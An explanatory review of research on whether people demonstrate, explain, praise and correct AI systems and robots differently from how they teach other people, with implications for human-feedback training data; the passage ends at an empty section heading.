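# Do people teach AI systems differently from how they teach other people?

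## What counts as teaching a machine differently?

Many AI systems learn partly from people. Someone guides a robot's arm through a task, writes a model answer for a chatbot, presses the thumbs-down button under a bad reply, or earns an hourly wage picking the better of two summaries, and developers turn the results into training data. People also show, explain, praise and correct when they teach each other. Researchers in robotics, education, psychology and economics have studied whether people teach machines in the same way. The answer matters to developers because a system trained on human judgements can also pick up the habits of the people who made them.

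A person who finds the same mistake in a colleague's work and in a chatbot's should correct both in the same way. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested a version of this case on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an algorithmic grading system had. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the mistake was attributed to a colleague and about 1.6 points away if it was attributed to the AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference.

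Only the label varied, so people do sometimes correct a machine's mistake less fully than a person's. But these teachers were checking a grader, and nobody told them it would learn from their corrections. Teaching needs a teacher, who gives demonstrations, instructions or feedback, and a learner, a person or machine that is meant to improve from them.

### Ways of teaching, and where the data go

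*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts teaching signals partly by what the teacher is trying to do. One of its examples is a household robot. In a demonstration, the robot's owner performs a task, such as wiping the table, for the robot to watch and copy. The owner can also give an instruction in words, such as which cleaner to use on wood. Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the learner did, such as praise, a minus point, a star rating or a thumbs-up. In a preference comparison, the owner watches two attempts and chooses the better one. Labelling means saying what something is, for example that a surface is varnished or that a sentence is an insult, and the person doing it may never see the learner.

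Real teaching mixes these kinds of signal. A teacher who changes a 5 to an 8 has both judged the first mark and supplied a better one. Metz and colleagues rate demonstrations and descriptions as more demanding for people than simple reactions, and note that an optional thumbs-up button attracts mostly people with strong opinions. Sumers, Ho and colleagues had people teach concepts by demonstration or in language to find out when each works better. A fair comparison of how people teach humans and machines therefore has to use the same kind of signal for both, because someone who talks to a child and clicks stars for a chatbot may only be using what each situation offers.

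Chatbot training uses different kinds of human input at different stages. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an early round in which the system learns to imitate example answers from people. Developers use people's preferences between answers to build a reward model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers show annotators (people, usually paid, who label or rate material used to train or test AI systems) two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. Over many such pairs, they adjust the network so that it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. The network can then score answers that no person has read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last step, in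 which the chatbot trains to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Developers use a reward model because training needs far more judgements than people can affordably supply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that people are inconsistent when they give numerical scores, so developers ask for comparisons instead. Even comparisons are expensive enough that developers now have language models do some of the judging, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. When the judges are human, the reward model learns only from their choices. If annotators habitually prefer a polite wrong answer to a curt right one, the model learns to score politeness highly, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

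Human-to-AI feedback means the judgements people give when they believe they are addressing, rating or training a machine, and human-to-human feedback means the judgements they give about other people's work. The distinction matters because, if the two differ systematically, a reward model trained on one will not accurately represent the other.

### Style, effort and honesty

People can teach a machine differently in style, effort or honesty. Style is how they teach, including the length of their sentences, exaggerated movements and how much praise accompanies each correction. Effort includes the time they spend, how often they repeat a demonstration and whether they read an answer to the end before rating it. Honesty is how closely their feedback matches what they think. Teachers can fall short of it through leniency, a tendency to rate work higher than their own standards warrant, or by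 marking good work down to steer a system.

The same entry in a dataset can come from any of the three. Suppose an annotator gives a muddled answer four stars out of five. They may have skimmed it. They may have read it carefully and thought it worth two stars, but not wanted to be unkind. Or they may use four stars to express disappointment. A developer who sees only the stars cannot tell which happened, and the remedies differ. Better pay or attention checks might reduce skimming, but they would not stop annotators from inflating ratings to be kind.

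Effort is the easiest to measure, because researchers can time it or count it. Honesty is much harder, because researchers need either the teacher's private opinion or a task with a known right answer. Goulas and colleagues had a known right answer, but the teachers' motives are still partly unclear. In their analysis, teachers who rated the AI grader's ability more highly tended to leave more of its harsh mark in place. Those teachers may have sincerely trusted it, in which case their marks were wrong but not dishonest.

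### Three causes that look alike

When people do teach machines differently, the learner's behaviour may be the whole reason. Robots are often slow and rarely nod, and a teacher might adjust in the same way to a person who behaved like that. Another possible cause is what the teacher believes the learner to be, regardless of how it behaves. Some teachers also know that their choices will shape a future system, which gives them a reason to think beyond the current learner.

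*The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues* (Cross, Ramsey and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes stimulus cues (how an agent looks and moves) from knowledge cues (what an observer believes about its origins). Volunteers in a brain scanner watched short films of a human or robot figure handling objects. The researchers told them that some films recorded a real person's movements and that a computer had generated the others, although the same animation software had made them all. Brain networks for perceiving people and for thinking about minds responded more to what the volunteers had been told than to whether the figure was a human or a robot. Other experiments have found the opposite, as *Beyond human-likeness* notes, so neither kind of cue can be dismissed in advance. The volunteers in the scanner were also only watching the figures, not teaching them.

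In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a "Theory of Machine", the set of ideas a person holds about how intelligent systems work, which can vary from one AI system to another. Someone who thinks a chatbot remembers past conversations has more reason to correct it than someone who thinks it forgets everything when the window closes. Participants in an experiment who are told only "this is an AI" have to rely on their own assumptions about how it works.

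Whether people know that their data will train an AI system is a separate question. A person can rate a chatbot's replies without knowing that the developer keeps the ratings, or grade letters written by human trainees knowing that a company will use the grades to train a writing assistant. Metz and colleagues include the teacher's knowledge about the agent among the circumstances that influence feedback, and they criticize current training methods for often failing to model them.

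### The slow robot

An invented example shows how easily these causes get mixed up. Volunteers teach a person and a robot to fold a towel. The person copies each fold at once, while the robot needs several seconds to track the cloth. The volunteers take 20 seconds over a demonstration for the person and 30 seconds for the robot. They may have slowed down because they think machines are unintelligent, or they may just have waited for the robot to catch up.

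To find out, a researcher needs the combinations that are missing. A mechanical arm could do the folding every time, quickly for some volunteers and slowly for others. The researcher tells half of each group that a person in the next room steers the arm, and the other half that a program does. Suppose the demonstrations then take this long:

| | Told that a person steers the arm | Told that a program steers the arm |
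|---|---|---|
| Quick arm | 20 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Slow arm | 29 seconds | 30 seconds |

The original experiment compared the top left cell with the bottom right and found a difference of ten seconds. Nine of those seconds come from the arm's speed and one from belief. If the top right cell were 29 seconds and the bottom left 21, nearly all of the same difference would come from belief. The original experiment cannot distinguish between these two cases.

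Something similar happened in a study with the roles reversed, in which people were learning and the AI was supposedly teaching. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults a coding tutorial in which one language model wrote all the feedback. Some participants got feedback labeled as AI after 5 seconds, some got it with the same label after 60 seconds, and some got it after 60 seconds under the name of a human teaching assistant. The longer wait alone led people to write more complex programs. Outside the laboratory, AI feedback is usually instant and human feedback is usually slow, so anyone who simply compared the two would have mistaken an effect of the delay for an effect of having a human teacher.

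### How experiments try to separate them

The most direct design has the same person teach both learners. People vary a great deal as teachers, and comparing each person with themselves removes that variation. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) gives this reason for testing each participant both with and without feedback from an artificial learner. However, the order of the conditions can affect the results. Everyone in that study taught without feedback first, so practice may account for some of any later improvement. Having half the participants start with each condition corrects for most of this effect, but people may still notice what the experiment compares and behave as they think they should.

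In studies with separate groups, such as the Greek grading study, researchers randomly assign each participant to one learner. Participants never see the other version, so the purpose is harder to guess. But differences between individuals add noise to the comparison, so researchers need many more participants.

Either design can include a belief manipulation, in which researchers vary only what they tell participants about the learner, and the learner behaves the same way for everyone. This is easy with a written exercise but harder with a learner that responds. If people who think they are teaching a machine give clearer demonstrations, their learner will improve faster, and after a few rounds the two groups will be responding to different behaviour. Researchers can prevent this by scripting the learner's progress in advance, but then its progress doesn't depend on how well anyone teaches.

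Another way to keep the behaviour similar is the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which participants deal with a system that a human secretly controls (*On LLM Wizards*, 2024). In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), one researcher played both a "human tutor" and an "AI tutor" for 27 computing students, again with the participants as learners. For the first ten participants, the researcher knew which tutor they were playing and might have acted differently without meaning to. After that, both tutors used the same account, so the researcher no longer knew. The chats before and after the change did not differ significantly, though with so few students a small difference could easily have been missed. The problems also varied from session to session, and nine participants said this might explain why one tutor had seemed better.

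Few researchers seem to have checked for such things. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots and found that only 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors. Most (90.7%) restricted what the wizard could say or do, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could recognise, so the supposed robot may understand even mumbled speech. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) objects that hidden humans supply abilities that are difficult or even impossible to build. This objection is weaker against a study of belief, which needs only a convincing learner, than against a study of robots. But people's patience with a wizard may be a poor guide to their patience with a machine that really misunderstands them.

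Many experiments on teaching machines include no human learner. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), participants teach a card-sorting rule to virtual learners that respond in different ways, and they earn an extra dollar for stopping as soon as the learner has learned it. This design can show which responses make teaching more efficient, but not whether people teach machines differently from how they teach other people, because there is nothing to compare the results with. If volunteers praise a robot seven times out of ten, they might praise a child just as often. A figure for children from another study would come from a different task and different participants. A machine-only experiment can still isolate the effect of knowing that ratings will be used for training, if the researchers tell half the participants that their ratings will train the next version and tell the others that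 they will not.

### When participants do not believe the story

Designs that rely on deception work only if people believe the deception. In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), seven of the researchers interviewed named hiding the wizard as a challenge. Now that chatbots are capable, people also suspect the opposite, that the human is a machine. One student in the experiment by Vu and colleagues thought the human tutor either was imitating an AI or was one. Of the 50 people whom Morris and Maes told about a human teaching assistant, 23 did not believe the assistant was human.

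Disbelief on that scale can hide a real effect. Suppose people put in ten more minutes of effort when they believe their pupil is human, but 46% of those told the pupil is human don't believe it. If the doubters behave as they would for a machine, the group's average rises by only 5.4 minutes. But doubters may behave differently. In the coding tutorial, they wrote less complex programs than people who knew from the start that their feedback came from an AI. Enough participants like that could cancel or reverse the average effect.

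Leaving the doubters out, as Cross and colleagues did with 6 of their 29 volunteers, creates a different problem. Researchers can randomly assign which story participants hear, but not whether they believe it, and believers may be more trusting people to begin with. Morris and Maes found no significant differences between believers and doubters in coding experience, age or prior opinion of AI. That is somewhat reassuring, but they still warn against drawing causal conclusions from comparing the two groups. They also suspect that two of their own questions about AI, which participants had answered a day or two earlier, caused some of the doubt.

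## Do people show and explain tasks differently to a machine?

When parents show a baby how something works, they come closer, repeat steps, make wider movements and pause more often. Researchers call this exaggerated style "motionese", after "motherese", the sing-song speech that adults use with infants. The pauses and wider movements may help a baby notice where one step ends and the next begins. Robots that learn from demonstrations have a similar problem, because their cameras record one continuous movement and their software must identify which parts matter. If people spontaneously demonstrated tasks to robots in the same way, engineers could build learning methods that rely on these cues.

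### Teaching a baby, an adult and a robot

Many roboticists assumed that people would treat robots like infants, but hardly anyone had tested this before 2009. *People modify their tutoring behavior in robot-directed interaction for action learning* (Vollmer, Lohan and colleagues, 2009) compared how people demonstrated actions to infants aged 8 to 11 months, to other adults and to a simulated robot under the same conditions. The robot looked at whatever stood out most in the scene, even if it was irrelevant to the task.

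People moved their hands more slowly for infants than for adults, and most slowly for the robot. Their pauses, range of movement and gaze also varied with the learner, and the demonstrations for infants and for the robot changed in different ways as the sessions went on. People therefore don't seem to have treated the robot simply as a baby who needed extra help, although their speed alone would suggest that they did.

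Vollmer's team argued that people will fully accept a robot as a partner only if its reactions show some understanding of what they are doing, and it doesn't just look at whatever stands out.

Some of the same researchers found a similar gap in speech. In *Mindful tutors*, Fischer, Foth and colleagues (2011) compared parents explaining everyday objects to preverbal infants with people explaining the same objects to a simulated robot. The two groups differed considerably on almost every measure of language and demonstration. This counts against the idea that people use one simplified way of speaking, such as baby talk, with any listener who seems limited.

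Neither study can show why people treated the robot differently. Parents have a relationship with their baby but not with the robot. Babies also grab at things, look away and laugh, and a parent responding to that will teach differently from someone facing a screen. People could have moved more slowly for the robot because of what they thought it was, how it behaved, or both.

### A picture instead of a pupil

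In *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008) asked 36 adults to demonstrate three tasks to photographs, which kept the learner's behaviour from influencing the teacher. The tasks were sorting coloured cards, tying a shoe and solving a small ring puzzle. One photograph showed a three-year-old. Another showed a computer with a camera, which the researchers described as a program that could learn by watching and then act with a robotic arm. The third showed a man from an Amazonian tribe who was unfamiliar with Western culture, so that participants would not assume he already knew the tasks.

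Participants could not speak, so they taught only through movements and expressions. They looked at the pictures of people more often than at the computer, and when teaching them also pointed, smiled, repeated steps and deliberately showed mistakes more often. Herberg and colleagues counted these behaviors per second because the demonstrations differed in length, averaging 52 seconds for the toddler, 47 for the adult and 42 for the computer.

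These gestures only help a learner who understands the purpose behind a movement. A teacher who puts a ring on the wrong peg and shakes their head means "don't do this", but a machine that simply copied movements would copy the mistake. Herberg and colleagues think that participants left out such gestures because they did not expect the computer to understand intentions. The researchers expected people to compensate by making their movements easier to follow, and data from wrist sensors partly matched this prediction. Participants' hands travelled further and stopped more abruptly for the computer, but they also moved faster, which was the opposite of the prediction and of what happened with the simulated robot. Taken together, the differences in movement fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06, when the usual threshold is .05). Participants may have been imitating the way they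 imagined a machine would move.

Participants were teaching photographs, which could not respond. Teachers normally adjust when a pupil looks puzzled or reaches for the wrong ring. Herberg and colleagues chose photographs to exclude such adjustments, and they expected this to make any differences smaller. The lack of response is a good reason not to treat the results as a guide to real lessons, and it may explain why the speeds went in opposite directions. But it does not account for the main result, because participants smiled more at the toddler's photograph even though it was just as unresponsive as the computer's.

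A more worrying feature of the design is that each participant demonstrated a task to all three pictures in a row before starting the next task, which made the comparison hard to miss. Herberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may have exaggerated the differences because they sensed what the experiment was about. In an earlier pilot study without this arrangement, only 2 of 10 measures differed between a person and a computer. Someone who teaches only a robot may adjust their demonstrations much less than these participants did.

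### The same robot with two descriptions

A later experiment also varied only what people believed about the learner, but this learner could move and answer. In 2017, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 students and university employees each teach a human and a humanoid robot (*Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*). Half met the robot first. Participants arranged toy boxes and towers however they liked in a model of the room, then told the learner how to arrange the full-size objects the same way.

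The researchers told 17 participants that the robot was autonomous and 16 that a person was operating it. In fact a person in a control suit and virtual-reality headset always moved the robot, while a second person chose its few phrases. The human learner also kept to "Okay", "Yes" and "No" wherever possible. The researchers then counted the words in each participant's instructions:

| What participants heard about the robot | Average words to the human | Average words to the robot |
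|---|---|---|
| It is autonomous | 87 | 73 |
| A person operates it | 102 | 205 |

Participants used significantly more words with the "operated" robot than with the "autonomous" one (205 versus 73, p = .008), but the rest of the table does not support the conclusion that people explain more when they think a human mind is listening. Participants gave the "autonomous" robot nearly as many words as they gave a human learner in the same room. They gave the "operated" robot twice as many words as the human learner, although both supposedly had a human mind.

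One transcript suggests a reason. A participant who believed a person was operating the robot gave commands such as "Turn right 90 degrees" and "Go forward point-two-five seconds". He seems to have pictured the operator as a driver who needed directions. Step-by-step commands take many more words than asking someone to move a box across the room. When he later taught the human learner, he still asked for a box to go towards the wall for "point-two seconds". This is only one person, but it shows how a style adopted for a robot can carry over to the next pupil. That is a reason for caution about experiments in which the same people teach both robots and humans.

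Individuals also varied widely around the average of 205 words. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average, was 182 words for the "operated" robot and between 43 and 46 in the other three cases. Nobody can use fewer than zero words, so a spread that wide means a few people probably talked at great length. In a group of 16, one person who used 700 words instead of 100 would raise the average by almost 40. The participants had also designed their own arrangements, and some were harder to describe than others. When Bennett and colleagues took this into account, the difference between the two descriptions of the robot became weaker but remained significant (p = .02). What people believed about the robot probably changed how much they said, but another group of 33 might easily show a much smaller effect.

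Bennett and colleagues were mainly interested in politeness. They counted indirect requests, such as "Can you move the box?", which is literally a question about ability. Among people who thought the robot was autonomous, 12 of 17 used at least one indirect request with the human, but only 5 of 17 did so with the robot. Among people who thought a person was operating it, 8 of 16 did so with the human and 9 of 16 with the robot. The test of whether the robot's description made the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053).

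Bennett and colleagues conclude that people are equally polite to humans, autonomous robots and operated robots, because the share of instructions phrased indirectly did not differ significantly. They also point out that some participants used only indirect requests even with the "autonomous" robot. But 33 people are too few to establish that the rates are the same. The counts lean towards less politeness for a machine, and the researchers accept that the description may have had this effect. Their data support building robots that understand indirect requests more strongly than they support the claim that people make such requests equally often to humans and robots.

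Participants also rated the robot as less capable than the human, no matter who they thought was controlling it. They even doubted that it would understand a broad instruction such as "Arrange the blocks like this", although half of them believed a person was listening. Telling people that a human is controlling a machine does not make them treat it like a human, because they still see the machine's body in front of them.

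### When the robot responds

In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) took the opposite approach by telling everyone the same thing about a robot and varying what it did. Fifty-nine adults with little or no experience of robots sat across a table from a full-size humanoid and taught it eight everyday actions. After each demonstration the robot performed the action, and the teacher could then demonstrate again or move on. The researchers had decided in advance whether the robot would copy the whole movement or just take the object straight to its final position, so it was not really learning.

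Copying only the end position looks like a mistake when the movement is the point of the action, as in wiping a window. In hanging up a phone, by contrast, what matters most is where the handset ends up. People demonstrated an action 1.6 times on average when the robot copied the whole movement, and 2.6 times when it copied only the end position. In the second case, they gave about three demonstrations if the movement was what mattered. They also tended to simplify the next demonstration after an incorrect attempt, whereas after a more successful one they emphasised the important parts.

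The robot's gaze affected even the first demonstration, before the robot had attempted anything. For one group of participants, the robot followed the object with its eyes or looked ahead to where the object was going. For another, it stared at a fixed point. People teaching the attentive robot took 9.0 seconds over a demonstration, compared with 6.7 seconds for the staring one, and moved their hands about a quarter more slowly. For a third group, the robot looked from place to place at random, with timings based on the gaze of small children. Those demonstrations took 8.9 seconds, about as long as for the attentive robot.

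So people may slow down for a robot that moves its eyes even when the eye movements show no understanding. This would help explain the 2009 results, since the simulated robot also moved its gaze without understanding the task, and people moved their hands most slowly for it. It explains the results with photographs less well. None of the photographs moved, yet people made faster movements for the computer than for the humans, so some of that difference must have come from what people believed about each.

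How a learner is described and how it behaves can both change how people teach it. The evidence for behaviour is stronger. Vollmer's later experiment had more participants, and the robot's responses affected the length, speed and number of demonstrations, whereas the main result about description comes from a word count that a few talkative people could have inflated. None of these experiments varied both in the same task, so it is unclear which matters more. The task also made a large difference. People took 9.8 seconds to demonstrate actions where the movement mattered and 6.6 seconds for those where only the end position did, a bigger gap than the one between the attentive and the staring robot.

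The 2014 experiment also had no human learner, and people might hurry just as much with a person who stares blankly at the table.

### Writing to chatbots

Chatbots have no hands or eyes, so people mostly have to explain tasks to them in words. According to the overview of earlier research in *What Do We See in Them?* (2021), people use more concise sentences with computers than with other people, and fewer pronouns that refer back to something already mentioned. They also reuse their partner's exact words more when they believe the partner is a computer, and even more when they believe the computer is basic rather than advanced. People seem to be compensating for a listener they expect to be limited. If so, they should do this less as machines get better at conversation.

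For the reuse of words, it may have faded already. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how far ChatGPT users pick up its wording, and compared them with people in two collections of conversations between humans, one about everyday life and one about technical support. The measure is a simple subtraction:

convergence = (how often a person uses a type of word right after their partner has used it) − (how often the person uses it in general)

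If someone uses words like "not" or "never" in 30% of their messages, but in 38% of their replies to messages that contain such words, the score is 0.08. For common grammatical words, ChatGPT users averaged 0.035, people in everyday conversations 0.036 and people in technical support about 0.02. Scores for nouns were also close, at 0.14 for ChatGPT users and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the others. Blevins suggests that once a chatbot writes fluently enough, people adapt to it much as they adapt to each other, largely unconsciously.

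People may still write to chatbots differently from how they write to each other. The measure subtracts each person's usual habits, so someone who is always curt can get the same score as someone who is always polite. The conversations also covered different topics, and the ChatGPT users were talking to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Customers seem to write less politely and formally to chatbots than to human customer-service agents. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to assistants based on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they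 were.

Because these were real conversations, the result is more relevant to everyday use but harder to interpret. The comparison did not control for what problems the two groups of customers had, and those who reached a human agent may have had more delicate ones. The difference of 14.5% on a five-point scale is also modest.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classed users as "blunt" in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations with AI and as "polite" in only 5.6%. But it counted bare requests without softening words as blunt, and it didn't compare them with messages to people. Many messages between colleagues would probably count as blunt too. Averages can also hide quite different styles. In 30 conversations about cooking, *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) found users ranging from extremely polite to purely efficient.

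### Do people explain more or less to an AI?

Zhang and Yu also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, but length is not among the six qualities they report. An earlier study that they summarise supports this better. Gnewuch and colleagues (2024) looked at customer services that combined chatbots with human staff. Customers who knew that humans were involved wrote more words per message and used more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

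Other experiments have found that people write more to an AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had students describe abstract figures so that a partner could pick the right one from a grid. The partner was either another student or the language model GPT-5, and nobody told the students which. Pairs of students quickly developed nicknames for the figures and went from 20 words per description to 6. Student and GPT-5 pairs still used about 30 words at the end. That average includes GPT-5's long descriptions, but Jones and colleagues report that the students also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other.

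The students paired with GPT-5 had good reason to keep explaining, because their partner kept choosing the wrong figure. By the last round, these pairs got the right figure about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for pairs of students. Believing that their partner was an AI may also have played a part, since 83% of the students paired with GPT-5 said afterwards that it was one.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Pairs that included GPT-5 then used no more words than pairs of students, and 59% of GPT-5's partners thought it was human, although accuracy was still lower than between humans. Some of the change in length came from GPT-5 itself writing less, but the result shows that the length of these conversations depends heavily on how the AI behaves. In *Mind the Style* (2026), however, giving a chatbot a different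 communication style made no detectable difference to the length of people's messages.

Whether people seem to explain more to an AI or to a person can also depend on whether researchers measure single turns or whole conversations. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compared spoken practice conversations in which language learners talked to an AI or to another person. The learners averaged 18 words per turn with the AI and 12 with the person, but conversations with the AI had only a third as many turns. On those averages, they said roughly half as much to the AI overall.

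In joint work, people seem to explain more and show less when their partner is an AI. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either a human or an AI teammate on advertisements for a think tank's report. The AI could write and edit text and choose images, much like a human teammate. People with an AI teammate sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of their messages contained suggestions, instructions and plans. Human pairs spent a larger share of their messages on rapport and concern for each other. People with an AI teammate also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, which are a way to show a partner what they want.

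Random assignment rules out that a different kind of person chose to work with an AI. But the AI teammates also behaved differently from the human ones, so the experiment measures the combined effect of a partner's identity and behaviour. Ju and Aral found that people who recognised their partner as an AI wrote more about the task and less about personal matters. This could be an effect of believing the partner was an AI, but an AI that behaved more mechanically would have been easier to recognise, so its behaviour could also explain the difference.

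In the tutoring experiment by Vu and colleagues, the same person played both a "human" and an "AI" tutor, which comes closer to isolating the effect of believing that the tutor is an AI. The participants were learning rather than teaching, but they still had to explain their reasoning to the tutor. Fourteen of the 27 said afterwards that they had behaved the same way with both. Nine had been chattier or friendlier with the "human", and eight had made more direct and specific requests to the "AI". Seven had expected the human to understand more from context, so they spelled things out more for the AI. Three instead gave the AI half-formed thoughts and left it to organise them.

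These are the students' own accounts, and people don't always notice how they write. But the accounts help explain why the findings on length conflict. Someone who thinks an AI needs everything spelled out will write more, and someone who trusts it to make sense of a fragment will write less. Both will probably leave out the small talk, which may be why the drop in social language is more consistent across studies than any change in message length.

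### Tidying up messages for a machine

When a chatbot is trained on conversations between people, its users may write differently from the people in the training data. Zhang and Yu tested two remedies. They trained a small language model to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 opening messages from customers to human agents. Then they tested it on 1,357 messages customers had sent to chatbots.

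One attempted remedy was to tidy up the chatbot messages before the model processed them. Claude rewrote those with low scores for grammar, politeness or vocabulary so that they resembled messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9% relative to the original messages. Zhang and Yu suspect that the rewriting removed subtle clues to what the customer wanted.

The other remedy was to change the training data. Claude rewrote the 13,000 messages in two styles, one minimal and one elaborate and courteous. In the minimal style, a polite request for help with a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?" Training only on the minimal versions reduced accuracy by 2.6%, even though they were meant to resemble what people write to chatbots, and training only on the courteous versions reduced it by 1.8%. Training on the originals and both sets of rewrites raised it by 2.9%.

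Zhang and Yu credit the variety of styles for this improvement. But combining the three sets also gave the model about three times as many examples, and they do not report a test with the same number of examples in a single style. All the changes were small. They published only relative changes, but if the model had started at 80% accuracy, rewriting the customers' messages would have lowered its accuracy by about one and a half percentage points.

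## Do people praise and punish machines as they do people?

People may be kinder or harsher when they praise or criticise a machine than they would be to a person. They may also give a reward a different meaning from the one built into the software, which can cause problems even when their feedback is sincere.

### Plus points for a robot dog

Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008), in *The carrot and the stick*, directly compared praise for humans and machines. In the first of their two experiments, they told 12 students that they were playing in a tournament against teams in other cities. Each student teamed up in turn with a human, a computer and three robots: a machine-like humanoid, a very human-like android and AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. The students never met their partners and saw only pictures of the robots. Both team members named or counted objects in pictures, and the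 student could give the partner plus points for correct answers and minus points for mistakes. Every partner got 20% of the answers wrong in one set of tasks and 40% in another.

The five partners did not differ significantly in how often they received points or in how many they received at a time. Bartneck and colleagues report some differences between particular partners. For example, the robot dog got minus points less often than the human when both made few mistakes. But five partners make ten pairs, and comparing ten pairs will often turn up a difference by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below .005, and their smallest was .020. With only 12 students, the experiment could also have missed a real difference, so it is weak support for their conclusion that people praise and punish computers and humans in the same way.

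Some students said they didn't want to punish the robot dog because it was "very cute", but they might have been just as reluctant to punish a real puppy.

In the second experiment, 25 students each played with a human and with AIBO. About half of them sat back to back with their partner and could hear AIBO's motors, while the others played from a separate room. The students gave AIBO plus points more often than they gave them to the human (p = .014), but not more points at a time. They gave both partners minus points equally often and in equal amounts. Being in the same room as the partner made no difference.

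The students also estimated how often they had praised each partner. Relative to their actual praise, their estimates were lower for AIBO than for the human (p = .036), and Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people favoured the robot dog without noticing. However, students underestimated their praise when a partner made few mistakes and overestimated it when a partner made many, so they did not always underestimate their praise for AIBO.

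### Few people believed in the robot

Few participants believed they had played with a real robot. After the first experiment, only one of the 12 students believed it, and two were unsure. After the second, 5 of 25 believed it, and having AIBO in the room did not make belief more likely. The participants who doubted it had good reason to, because the task was technically impossible for AIBO at the time.

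This makes it hard to describe the extra plus points as praise for a robot. Bartneck and colleagues do not report what the other 20 students thought they were playing with. Any who suspected a hidden person were praising a human, and any who suspected a prepared list of answers were praising no one. The experiment shows that people gave more praise to a partner that the researchers presented as a robot dog, but not that they would give more to a partner they believed was a robot. The students' disbelief could have hidden or exaggerated a difference.

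However, the researchers may have undercounted the students who believed in the robot. They asked about belief informally after the game, and they point out that asking whether someone "really believed" something suggests doubt. Some students may have believed in the robot while playing and changed their minds when they heard the question.

Low expectations could explain the extra praise better than any special feeling about machines. The researchers told the students that the task would be easy for humans and much harder for the robot. The students were more satisfied with AIBO's performance than with the human's, although both made the same number of mistakes. People similarly praise a four-year-old for counting to ten, but not an adult. A fairer comparison would use a human partner who finds the task difficult, such as a young child.

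It is also unclear whether the students were teaching. Nobody told them whether the points would affect their partner's later answers. The points counted towards a prize for the best individual, so students who wanted to win had a reason to be stingy with a human rival, and they may have minded losing to a robot dog less.

Bartneck and colleagues advise designers of learning robots to pay more attention to praise than to punishment, because praise seemed to depend more on what people expected. But paying more attention to punishment seems at least as reasonable. If people praise a robot because they expected little of it, their praise partly reflects those expectations. Minus points did not change with the partner, so they may be a more reliable measure of how well the robot is doing.

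### More reward than punishment

The remaining teaching experiments had no human learner for comparison, but they show what people mean when they press a reward button.

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is a number that usually comes from a formula, such as the score in a game. Engineers who wanted ordinary people to train robots often simply replaced the formula with a person. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether this works by having people teach a simulated robot.

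Thomaz and Breazeal found that people gave more reward than punishment and seemed to use rewards to guide the learner as well as to judge it, as Knox, Glass and colleagues summarise in *How humans teach agents*. For instance, a teacher might press the reward button when a kitchen robot turns towards a mixing bowl, meaning "yes, use that next", but the software would record a reward for having turned.

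People teaching machines strongly prefer reward to punishment. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of Thomaz and Breazeal's 18 participants gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was generally at its worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8% of the feedback was positive. Knox and Stone also examined two earlier experiments, in which 46 people had taught software to play the puzzle game Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these people, 45 gave more total reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs played so badly that they could not clear ten lines in a game, but even their teachers gave more reward than punishment.

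Teachers are not always this generous. In a later experiment with a maze, Knox and Stone varied how much the software took future rewards into account. When it looked only at the immediate reward, every teacher gave more reward than punishment. When it gave rewards in the distant future nearly full weight or more, most teachers gave more punishment than reward. One teacher, whose software was between these extremes, said that the robot hardly responded to rewards and that only punishment worked. People seem to start out generous and become less so if generosity doesn't work. If they rate chatbots just as generously, a reward model trained on their ratings could reproduce their leniency.

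### Teaching, or only commenting

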